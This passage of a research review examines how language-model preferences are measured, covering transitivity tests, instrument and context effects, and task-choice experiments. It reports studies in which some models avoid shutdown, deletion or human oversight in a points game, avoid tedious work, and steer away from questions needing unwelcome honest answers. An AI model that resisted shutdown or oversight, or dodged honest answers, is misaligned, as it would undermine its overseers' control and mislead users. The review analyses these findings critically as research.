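| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

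The middle size did best both with and without reasoning. Outside the family, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suspect, but do not test, that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

Three sizes of one model are too few to overturn a correlation across 23 models, and Mazeika and colleagues measured something different. When the GPT-5.4 models compared steps of the same ladder directly, accuracy rose with size, from 95.8 to 98.4 to 99.0 per cent with reasoning off. The larger models are better at recognising the better of two similar outcomes, but not reliably better at keeping that order when each outcome is compared with something unrelated, such as an alligator or a tax reform. This second ability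 is closer to what people mean by having coherent values.

Reasoning raised the monotonicity score at every size of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points. Part of the gain probably comes from flat curves, because the share of rising trends fell by about ten points at each size. A model that reaches a rule such as "a life outweighs a mood" by reasoning will apply it at every step, which produces a flat curve. Other models gained much less, with increases of 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 fell by 9 points. The reasoning settings may not be comparable across models, since the researchers capped GPT-5.4's output at 150 or 200 tokens and that of the other reasoning models at 3,000.

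### A test of strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks involved taste or morality. In one, the model chose the funnier of two jokes, and in the other, it chose which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on driverless cars. The other two tasks, choosing the more populous of two American cities and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, had correct answers. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, at its default temperature.

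The researchers sort the items by average win rate and check all 19,600 sets of three for strong transitivity. Their statistic is the average amount by which the model's choice share falls short of the minimum that strong transitivity requires. For example, if the minimum is 0.8 and the model's share is 0.7, the shortfall is 0.1.

Chance alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a choice probability, requiring only that the curve never decrease, and simulate 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfall is significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task.

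Mixing several prompts can create such shortfalls, so they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess appeared in all eight for each of the 27 model-task pairs they report.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise explains the choices. This conclusion doesn't cover Thurstone's model with unequal variances, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted in 2025, so most of the new evidence is compatible with that model. The shortfalls don't count against it, whether the researchers pool the prompts or hold them fixed. A second statistic, which measures how far the odds depart from the multiplication rule, doesn't count against it either, because unequal variances also break that rule.

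A preference cycle would count against the 2025 model, and Chawla and colleagues show one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a strong margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one example out of 19,600 triples, and they don't report how many cycles exceed chance. That count, for each language model within a fixed prompt, would be far more relevant to the 2025 model than the shortfalls are.

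The excess may also come from the random letters, such as "K" or "R", that label the items. According to the algorithm in the appendix, the program draws two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model slightly favours K, with a logit bonus of 0.5, it will choose the item labelled K over an equally good one 62% of the time, whatever the wording or order. Another pair with other letters may tilt the opposite way, and across three equally good items such tilts can easily produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated within fixed letters but did not do this. Drawing new letters for every answer would remove the problem.

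Passing a test of transitivity can also be uninformative. Researchers usually assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a data set may pass only because it is small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. With three options and 20 answers per pair, the test roughly requires that the first option be chosen over the third at least 15 times. The first must also be chosen over the second, and the second over the third, by margins such as 14 to 6 and 13 to 7. With more options, every set of three has to pass. Among hundreds of outcomes, some set of three will almost certainly be too closely matched, so 20 answers per pair could seldom establish that all of a model's choices are transitive. Toyoda's simulations use between 100 and 900 answers per pair.

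### Several sets of scores in one model

To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture Bradley–Terry model, which draws one of up to five sets of scores, called components, for each answer. In component $k$, the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the log score of item $i$ in that component and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model simply flips a coin. The coin flip allows for questions on which a model would rather not choose.

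They summarise the result as an effective number of components. Two components with equal weights count as 2, and two with weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4. In the table, the first figure is the median excess shortfall over the eight prompt conditions, in percentage points, and the figure in brackets is the effective number of components. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

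| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 (1.6*) | 7.8 (4.9) | 1.7 (3.0) | 2.1 (4.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 (2.0) | 2.6 (3.9) | 1.7 (2.2) | 1.9 (2.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 (1.0) | 8.6 (1.9) | 2.4 (1.0) | 4.1 (1.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 (3.1) | 3.3 (1.0) | 1.1 (1.0) | 3.1 (1.0) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 (3.5*) | 9.2 (2.4) | 6.3 (4.9) | 7.7 (1.0) |
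| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 (1.9) | 3.9 (2.8*) | 3.0 (3.0) | 5.5 (4.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 (1.0) | 8.6 (2.9) | 0.02 (1.1) | not given (3.0*) |

If several rankings caused the inconsistency, the cells with the most components should have the largest shortfalls. But the correlation between number of components and size of shortfall is only about 0.3 across the 27 complete cells. Eight cells need only one component, yet the choices in all eight violate strong transitivity more than the benchmark allows. OLMo's answers about half-lives need only one component and have one of the largest shortfalls in the table. Something other than a mixture of rankings must cause the inconsistency there, possibly unequal variances or letter bias.

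High counts are doubtful too. The fits allow at most five components, and when Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it recovered up to four components well and did worse with five. A count of 4.9 may mean that the mixture is approximating some other pattern. The fits also pool all the prompt wordings, so a component could be the ranking that a model gives under one of them.

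The mixture predicts held-out pairs better than a single set of Bradley–Terry scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The researchers test it against a single set of scores, with and without coin flips, but not against a Thurstone model that has a separate variance for each item, which is the obvious comparison for deciding whether the 2025 utilities need replacing.

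The strongest case for reading the components as values comes from human data. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine and found a main component, with 59 per cent of the weight, that protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives over those groups. Both are recognisable moral outlooks, and a human sample does contain people who disagree. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the main human component, with a correlation of 0.68. The two components of the older Gemma 3 match neither human outlook.

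### Questions with correct answers

Plural values might explain disagreement about who should die in a car accident, but not disagreement about a city's population, which is a matter of fact. Yet four of the seven models needed more than two components for the city task. Three also did for the half-life task, and a fourth needed 1.99. An analyst who saw only the chosen letters could not tell which data sets were about morality and which were about geography.

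The number of components does not measure a model's knowledge. DeepSeek's model needs three components for cities, but its scores still track true populations closely. Three models have a single consistent ranking of half-lives, but Chawla and colleagues suspect that in such cases a model has too little information to produce conflicting rankings and falls back on one uninformative order.

Many of these violations may come from a model's confusion about particular items. For the DeepSeek model, 13.8 per cent of the triples that include Denver violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. A single Thurstone scale with a very wide bell curve for Denver would produce a roughly similar pattern. The wide curve would mean that the model has one estimate of Denver's size but is very unsure of it. A wide bell curve could also explain why a pedestrian's place in the Moral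 Machine shifts.

The factual tasks also allow a rough comparison between preferences and other judgements, which the 2025 study lacked. All seven models had a larger excess shortfall on the Moral Machine than on city populations, so moral choices seem less orderly than easy factual ones. But half-lives, a harder factual task, gave larger shortfalls than jokes in five of the six models with figures for both, so difficulty appears to matter at least as much as whether a question has a correct answer.

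Models can also be inconsistent when they judge what someone else would want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked how much that user would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model estimates the user would pay \$400 for a flight listed at \$360 and \$500 for one listed at \$520. The first is a gain of \$40 and the second a loss of \$20, so the second flight should have to become \$60 cheaper for the user to be indifferent.

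The answers often disagreed with this arithmetic. Depending on the model, between 42 and 88 per cent of such comparisons showed a statistically significant mismatch, and in 2 to 12.5 per cent the two methods favoured different offers. No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values across all the tests. The models were estimating values on a user's behalf, so these results show that their estimates can be inconsistent but are not evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

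## Experiments that change the wording, the instrument or the context

A researcher can keep the options the same and change how she asks about them. If a model's answers express a preference between a horse and a kayak, those answers should not change when she does this, apart from noise. Even swapping the order of the two options, the smallest such change, alters many answers.

### Always answering "A"

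GPT-4o's constant "A" in the choice between a car and \$3,000 was part of a wider pattern. Mazeika and colleagues drew five pairs at random from those on which a model had no firm preference. GPT-4o often favoured "A" on these pairs whatever the order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers interpret the constant letter as a sign of indifference. Averaging over both orders then gives each option a share of 50 per cent, which is how a random utility model represents indifference. Predictions improved after averaging, which the researchers consider strong evidence for their interpretation.

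On the rival reading, the model slightly prefers one option, a bonus for one letter overrides that preference, and averaging hides the bias. Let $g$ be the money's lead over the car in logits and $b$ the bonus for the letter A. The gap in favour of the money is $g + b$ when the money is option A and $g - b$ when it is option B. At a low temperature, the model answers "A" in both orders whenever $g$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. The money's share, averaged over the two orders, is then 50 per cent, although the model leans towards the car when $g$ is negative and towards the money when $g$ is positive. Averaging would improve the fit on this reading too, because 50 per cent describes a weak preference better than the 0 or 100 per cent that a single order gives.

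To separate these readings, a researcher could raise the sum from \$1,000 to \$10,000 in small steps and record the logits with the options in both orders. A constant bias toward a letter would add the same bonus at every sum. If the model relies on the letter only when it is indifferent, the bonus should appear around \$3,000 and disappear at other sums. Buchanan and Foster calculate such a bonus for their portfolios and say that it depends on the menu. The test has to use the size of the bonus, not the number of changed answers, because even a constant bonus changes answers mainly where the options are close.

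Option order affects answers even to questions that have a correct answer, which counts against reading order effects as indifference. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found performance gaps of about 13 to 85 per cent when they reordered the options in multiple-choice tests. They attributed the gaps to a position bias that acts when a model is unsure between its top choices. A model that is unsure whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia is not indifferent between two outcomes. It seems more likely that, for any kind of question, position decides the answer when the content does not.

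Averaging can also create differences that aren't there, such as making a model seem to dislike its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how often language models pick text that a model wrote. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions in 63 per cent of all trials, about 20 percentage points less often than it picked those of other models. But its choice depended on the order of the options in 72 per cent of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and only 26 per cent of the others. In the comparisons where order made no difference, it picked its own descriptions 83 per cent of the time, and the gap nearly vanished.

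### What correlations between utilities can miss

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the wording for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They rephrased the question, for example to "Which of these choices would you select?", and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after long records of software repairs. For each variation they fitted the utilities again and computed the correlation between the old and new means. They report high correlations throughout, far above those with randomly generated utilities. When they tracked seven outcomes at ten points in a growing software record, the utilities changed little.

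These checks rule out the idea that the utilities depend on the particular letters or on English. But a correlation over 500 very different outcomes mostly reflects the large differences between them. Suppose the average utilities of different kinds of outcome have a standard deviation of 1, and outcomes of the same kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a new wording completely reshuffled the outcomes within every kind, the correlation would still be

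$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.92$$

Exchange rates depend on these small differences. With a slope of 0.25 on the logarithm of the number of lives, a change of 0.17 in the utility gap between two countries doubles the exchange rate, and a correlation over the whole list would not reveal that change. Random utilities are also an easy baseline to beat, because any two rankings that put a cure above a disaster will correlate.

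In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster fitted their formula for three layouts of the same information. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the estimated risk aversion was 0.0033 with the standard prompt, 0.0039 with a compact table and 0.0021 with full sentences, and the formula fitted well each time. With the standard prompt, the formula gives a risky portfolio (return 8 per cent, standard deviation 30) a higher utility than a safe one (return 5 per cent, standard deviation 10), 4.8 against 4.6. With the table, the safe portfolio has the higher utility, 4.5 against 4.2.

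All the 2025 variations also kept the same basic instrument, a choice between two outcomes with a fixed label as the reply.

### Rating scales and a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how the answer format affects the responses of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature 0. On 180 questions from international opinion surveys, they listed the possible answers in ascending or descending order and asked for either the number of an answer or its text. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

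They then asked the models to judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote each cover letter in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the versions. The ratings shifted when the researchers asked for separate ratings instead of a comparison, changed the number of points on the scale, or cast the model as a career coach rather than a hiring manager. Asking for reasons first had the largest effects, though not for every contrast. Some of these changes are less trivial than the researchers suggest because, unlike reversing a list of answers, they could justify a different response. A coach and a manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that reasons may notice something it would otherwise miss.

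Their last experiment tests the exchange rates again. GPT-4o compared the value of lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries broadly like the one from 2025. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking comes from the instrument. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not test the ratio of ten to one. The neutral answers are also open to doubt, since developers train models to affirm that all lives count equally. Asking about unequal numbers of people would help, because a chooser who valued lives equally would save ten people over one, whatever their nationality. A model that still answered "No preference" would be declining to compare.

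Other studies suggest that forced choices conceal how often models would decline. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating preferences, and these made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of their answers, though "depends" does not mean indifference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that in tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely shifted the preferences measured in the models' remaining answers by more than five percentage points. So a forced choice can show the direction of a real preference even when the model would have preferred not to answer. Neutral options also introduce position effects. In the Korean study, changing only the order of the options switched 7.8 per cent of items between an answer and an abstention.

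### Points against shutdown

Another instrument pairs a reward with a penalty. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt set maximising points as the goal, but in five of the six categories choosing 3 carried a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. The penalty's intensity ranged from 0 to 10. In the sixth category, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each intensity and fitted a logistic curve to the share of 3s.

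Intensity had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category, but the researchers count only five of the 48 (10.4 per cent) as coherent. In one of these five the share changed gradually, and in the other four it switched at a threshold. Another 17 combinations showed what the researchers call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off.

The low figure is largely due to the definition of coherence. A combination counts as coherent only if its shares never reverse direction between neighbouring intensities. GPT-4o's share of answers in the deletion category ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and differed greatly between mild and severe risks, but it still counts as "weak" because it was not monotone. As with the value ladders, sampling noise alone can cause a reversal. With 50 answers per level, a chooser whose true share fell evenly from 100 to 0 per cent would show at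 least one reversal more than half of the time. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the share did not change at all. A model that always takes three points, as the prompt tells it to, is perfectly consistent, and the test shows only that none of the stated consequences outweighed the instruction. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

They also added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that this was the final round. A model that avoided shutdown only to earn more points later should then stop avoiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at an intensity of about 4 instead of 7, although oversight threatens future points no more in the last round than in earlier ones. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the fitted slope only moved from −0.20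 to −0.16, and this version of the experiment had a fifth of the data.

The study does not contradict the high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because it uses different outcomes, different models and a much stricter definition of coherence.

### News articles, vlogs and other contexts

Language models mostly make choices while doing a task someone has given them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the same comparisons while it was supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and once with no task. The model reasoned for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

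They compared 50 outcomes, from saved lives to debts and shutdowns, 20 times per pair in each context, and fitted a Thurstone model to each context separately. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, mostly by a few places within the same kind of outcome. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other contexts.

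To calculate exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest ratio in any context by the smallest. The median across pairs was 2.47 when averaged over the models, and ranged from 1.69 for the small Llama to 3.68 for Claude. Because these are ratios of utilities, the result does not mean that the number of lives traded for one life changes by a factor of 2.47. Sampling error alone would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. If it typically made each ratio wrong by 20 per cent, the largest would be about 1.6 times the smallest on average.

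Their controls for noise come from a related experiment, in which the models compared 15 countries on matters such as beauty and life expectancy. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, changing the context altered the choices significantly in 37 per cent of tests. Paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature in 5 per cent, which is what chance produces at the usual significance threshold. The contexts also shifted the rankings of all five models in the same way, towards countries of the Global South in the vlog and towards the Global North when the prompt gave no task. The bare question that most studies use therefore also biases the rankings.

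The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the context changes what a model prefers or what it predicts the reader wants. A person drafting a vlog for a client might also pick livelier countries without changing her own opinion. But the model's answer to a bare question could equally reflect what it predicts a researcher wants.

Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, ran a similar test on models' preferences about themselves. Four models chose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan asked about all 496 pairs of 32 qualities in eight framings, which varied whether improving one quality harmed the other, whether the update was for the model or another assistant, and whether the model or its developers chose. Honesty won 84 per cent of its comparisons on average and pride about 10 per cent.

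Only 26 of 384 comparisons between framings showed a significant shift, and 16 of these appeared when the update was for another assistant. In that framing, Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 37 per cent of comparisons, up from 18 per cent. The models may apply a different standard to other assistants, or training may have taught them not to claim pride for themselves.

The small number of shifts is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Yazan asked about each pair only twice per framing, once in each order, and the significant shifts with stated sizes all exceed 11 percentage points, so the test would probably miss smaller shifts. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B also changed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs when the options swapped places. Yazan counts such a pair as a tie, which pulls all the win rates towards 50 per cent and makes the framings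 look more alike.

### The same outcomes through five instruments

None of these studies can say whether their disagreements come from the models, the outcomes or the prompts, because they differ in all three. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, held the outcomes and models fixed and changed the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each:

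- the forced choice of Mazeika and colleagues
- the points game of Mikaelson and colleagues, with numbered intensities
- a version of that game with intensities in words, based on a 2024 study by Keeling and colleagues
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth another
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose

The instruments produce different kinds of number, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. Hung then used generalisability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, to divide the variation in the scores among its sources.

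| Source | What it measures | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | a ranking common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | how a model's ranking differs from the others' on every instrument | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | how an instrument shifts the ranking for all models | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | how an instrument shifts the ranking for one model in particular | 18.6% |
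| Repeats | differences between answers to the same question | 31.1% |

The figure of 87.6 per cent compares the fourth row with the second and is not a share of all the variance. Leaving repeats aside, the variance between models has a component of 0.1963 that depends on the instrument and one of 0.0279 that does not, and 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

Estimation error alone would put this figure above zero, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile and the instruments had no effect. The simulated figures averaged 0.278 and never exceeded 0.442. The real figure stayed between 0.784 and 0.934 when Hung left out any one instrument or model.

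The generalisability coefficient estimates how far a new set of instruments and repeats would reproduce the differences between models. With $n_I$ instruments and $n_R$ repeats it is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/n_I + 0.3279/(n_I n_R)}$$

Five instruments with five repeats give a coefficient of 0.348. A study would need about 38 instruments to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases. With one instrument, even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.12.

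The coefficient is low partly because the models resemble one another. The profiles of those in the final analysis correlated at 0.62 to 0.95, so there was little difference to detect. A researcher who wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes can count the common ranking as signal and the instrument's general shifts as error. Calculated this way from Hung's components, the coefficient is higher, at 0.65 for five instruments, but a single instrument is still a poor guide, at 0.27. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments.

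Similar instruments produced similar rankings of the outcomes. Averaged over the models, the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two points games at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numbered game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung concedes that the negative figure may come from a mistake in the direction of one scale. The instruments also differ in what they measure. In a forced choice, the model picks the better of two outcomes, while the game measures how intense one outcome must be before it outweighs a few points. A ranking by thresholds depends on what counts as a 10 for each outcome, and the longest shutdown imaginable has no obvious equivalent in free time. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using different questions, and a person could rank the outcomes differently on each without being inconsistent.

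The correlations between instruments cover all eight models, but the variance shares and the coefficients cover only five, because that part of the analysis needs a score in every cell. It leaves out Hermes, Claude and Llama. Hermes, a model built on Llama 3.1, reached the length limit in about a third of its replies. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Llama also had gaps. The analysis includes Gemini, although 96 per cent of its exchange-rate answers were zero, and rescaling such scores magnifies the few that are not zero.

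It is also a short study by one author, who wrote it during a research sprint and collected all the answers in 102 minutes through one service and in one language. Hung wrote some of the prompts for it and did not build a planned behavioural test. The estimate of 38 instruments assumes that future instruments would be like random draws from the same pool as these five, two of which are nearly the same. The precise numbers would probably change in a larger study, but the gap between 0.876 and the simulated figures is wide enough that the main finding would probably hold.

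### Shifts that more sampling cannot remove

In the studies above, changes in temperature, and to a large extent paraphrases, behave like the noise in a random utility model, which averages out over more answers. But the effects of changing the instrument or the context remain however many times the researcher repeats the question, and they often run in the same direction for several models.

A random utility model can still fit data that contain such shifts. Suppose a language model picks the horse over the kayak 90 per cent of the time in a news article and 20 per cent of the time in a vlog. With equal numbers of each prompt, the pooled share is 55 per cent, and a Thurstone fit gives a small utility gap with a lot of noise. With three news prompts for every vlog prompt, the share is 72.5 per cent and the gap is larger. The fit may be good both times, but the utilities depend on the researcher's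 mixture of prompts as well as on the language model.

A constant letter bonus is the easiest shift to correct, because it cancels when the researcher averages the logits over both orders. If a context raises debts in the ranking and lowers animals, each outcome needs a separate utility in each context, so the 50 outcomes and five contexts of Trhlik and colleagues require 250 utilities. The broad order, such as saved lives above money and money above debts, changes little between contexts, so a single scale can represent it. Finer rankings and exchange rates depend on both the model and the prompt, and a claim about them has to specify both.

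## Task choices, behaviour and developers' welfare assessments

If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, they should predict its answers to further questions of the same kind and also help predict how well it works for a reward, which task it takes on and which conversations it leaves.

Researchers disagree about what counts as behaviour. *Mind the Gap* derives a model's "revealed" preferences from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action and a loss for those that support the rejected one. These wins and losses determine Elo ratings for 16 values. The method tests whether a model applies its stated values to particular cases, but the model never carries out the actions it chooses.

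### Preferred outcomes as rewards for good work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models write better when they stand to gain an outcome they prefer. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: people of different religions saved, people of different countries saved, animals saved, and political policies. The 28 fits, one per model and domain, predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

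The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and Chinese-to-English translations. In each prompt, the task was a competition, and a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

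The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. This result could also mean that the judges can't recognise better work, or that the models can't produce it, so Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same tasks.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
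|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Adds a plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Sponsor funds a harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The judges could evidently tell texts apart, and the models could do better when asked, since the plea for effort raised the win rate by 27 points. The top of the first interval, by contrast, is less than four points above an even split. The plea also lengthened essays by 17 words on average, compared with 0.3 words for a preferred outcome. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. Essays written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written for a competition with no stated prize.

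In three of the domains, each outcome combines a group with a number saved, so the top third of a ranking presumably contains many of the larger numbers. If so, the models did not work harder for their preference for saving more lives, which almost everyone would endorse, or for their questionable preferences between nationalities. They may not have believed in the sponsor. Or they may do the same quality of work whoever benefits, as a conscientious translator does, although the effect of the plea shows that they were not already doing their best.

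The results for harmful causes show that a model takes the sponsor into account. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and they removed outright refusals before judging. The weaker texts may be partial refusals, which a model could produce without ranking outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern", because they do not motivate the models. That is a fair conclusion about effort, but a model that valued some nationalities above others could still do harm through its recommendations, even if it worked equally hard for everyone. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or null. On this evidence, elicited preferences may predict what a model selects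 or recommends, but not how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues study selection directly by having 20 models choose between two tasks at a time, at temperature 1. The models come from ten providers and range from a small Llama to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model names its choice on the first line of its reply and then has to carry out that task. Economists use similar designs because people who get what they pick have a reason to pick what they want. For a language model, the only stake is having to do the task. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores with an extra term for position bias.

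The first experiment offered two versions of the same job, one exactly twice as long as the other. Three kinds of job were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that simply avoided long answers would favour the shorter version equally in both groups. At matched output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative.

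This gap grew with a model's score on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which is not significant with so few models.

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to tedium emergent because developers have no commercial reason to train it and often reward models for doing dull work. But each entry in a list of 160 temperatures could be wrong in a way that a crossword clue could not, so a model trained to be accurate might choose the shorter list to avoid errors rather than tedium. Offering the model a tedious job that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word many times, would show which it is avoiding. The preference could also come from human writing, in which people often complain about repetitive work. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare,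 so they could not tell what came from pre-training and what from later training.

### "Leisure" and unwelcome honesty

To study what they call leisure, Wang and colleagues first let each model write 20 essays on any subject. Another model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then had a language model write 20 questions, based on such texts, that would elicit similar ones. They mixed these with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories and had each model choose which question to answer in each of 900 pairs.

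Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests for product recommendations and for ethical judgments scored well below average in all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which corresponds to the top category winning 97 per cent of direct comparisons.

"Leisure" here means only that the best answer to a question resembles what models write when they may write anything, and does not imply rest or enjoyment. A language model wrote the leisure questions, while Quora users wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions, and other researchers have found that models tend to favour text written by a model. Having people write questions about memory and silence would show how much of the leisure questions' lead comes from their subject matter.

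What models do when free to choose also depends on the setting. When the researchers gave them a command line and web search, the models' interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns such as Mandelbrot sets, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Leisure questions based on those sessions would have been quite different.

The researchers used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of individual features while holding others constant. Models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, equivalent to odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing it. A high risk of harm lowered the rating by only 120 points, while obscenity lowered it by 463.

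Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome answers covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to disappoint the asker. However, the experiment shows only which question a model answers when it has an alternative, not whether it would be dishonest if it had to answer. A model might also reasonably avoid telling a stranger something painful when it knows little about her. The estimates also depend on who labelled the questions. The main results use each model's own labels, and the resulting scores correlated at only 0.64 with scores based on the models' consensus labels.

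### Performed choices and the claim about scale

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. On the Quora questions, more capable models were less likely to have cyclic preferences (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51). Preferences also strengthened with capability on 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. These results extend the pattern to tasks that models perform, to newer models and to measures of capability other than MMLU.

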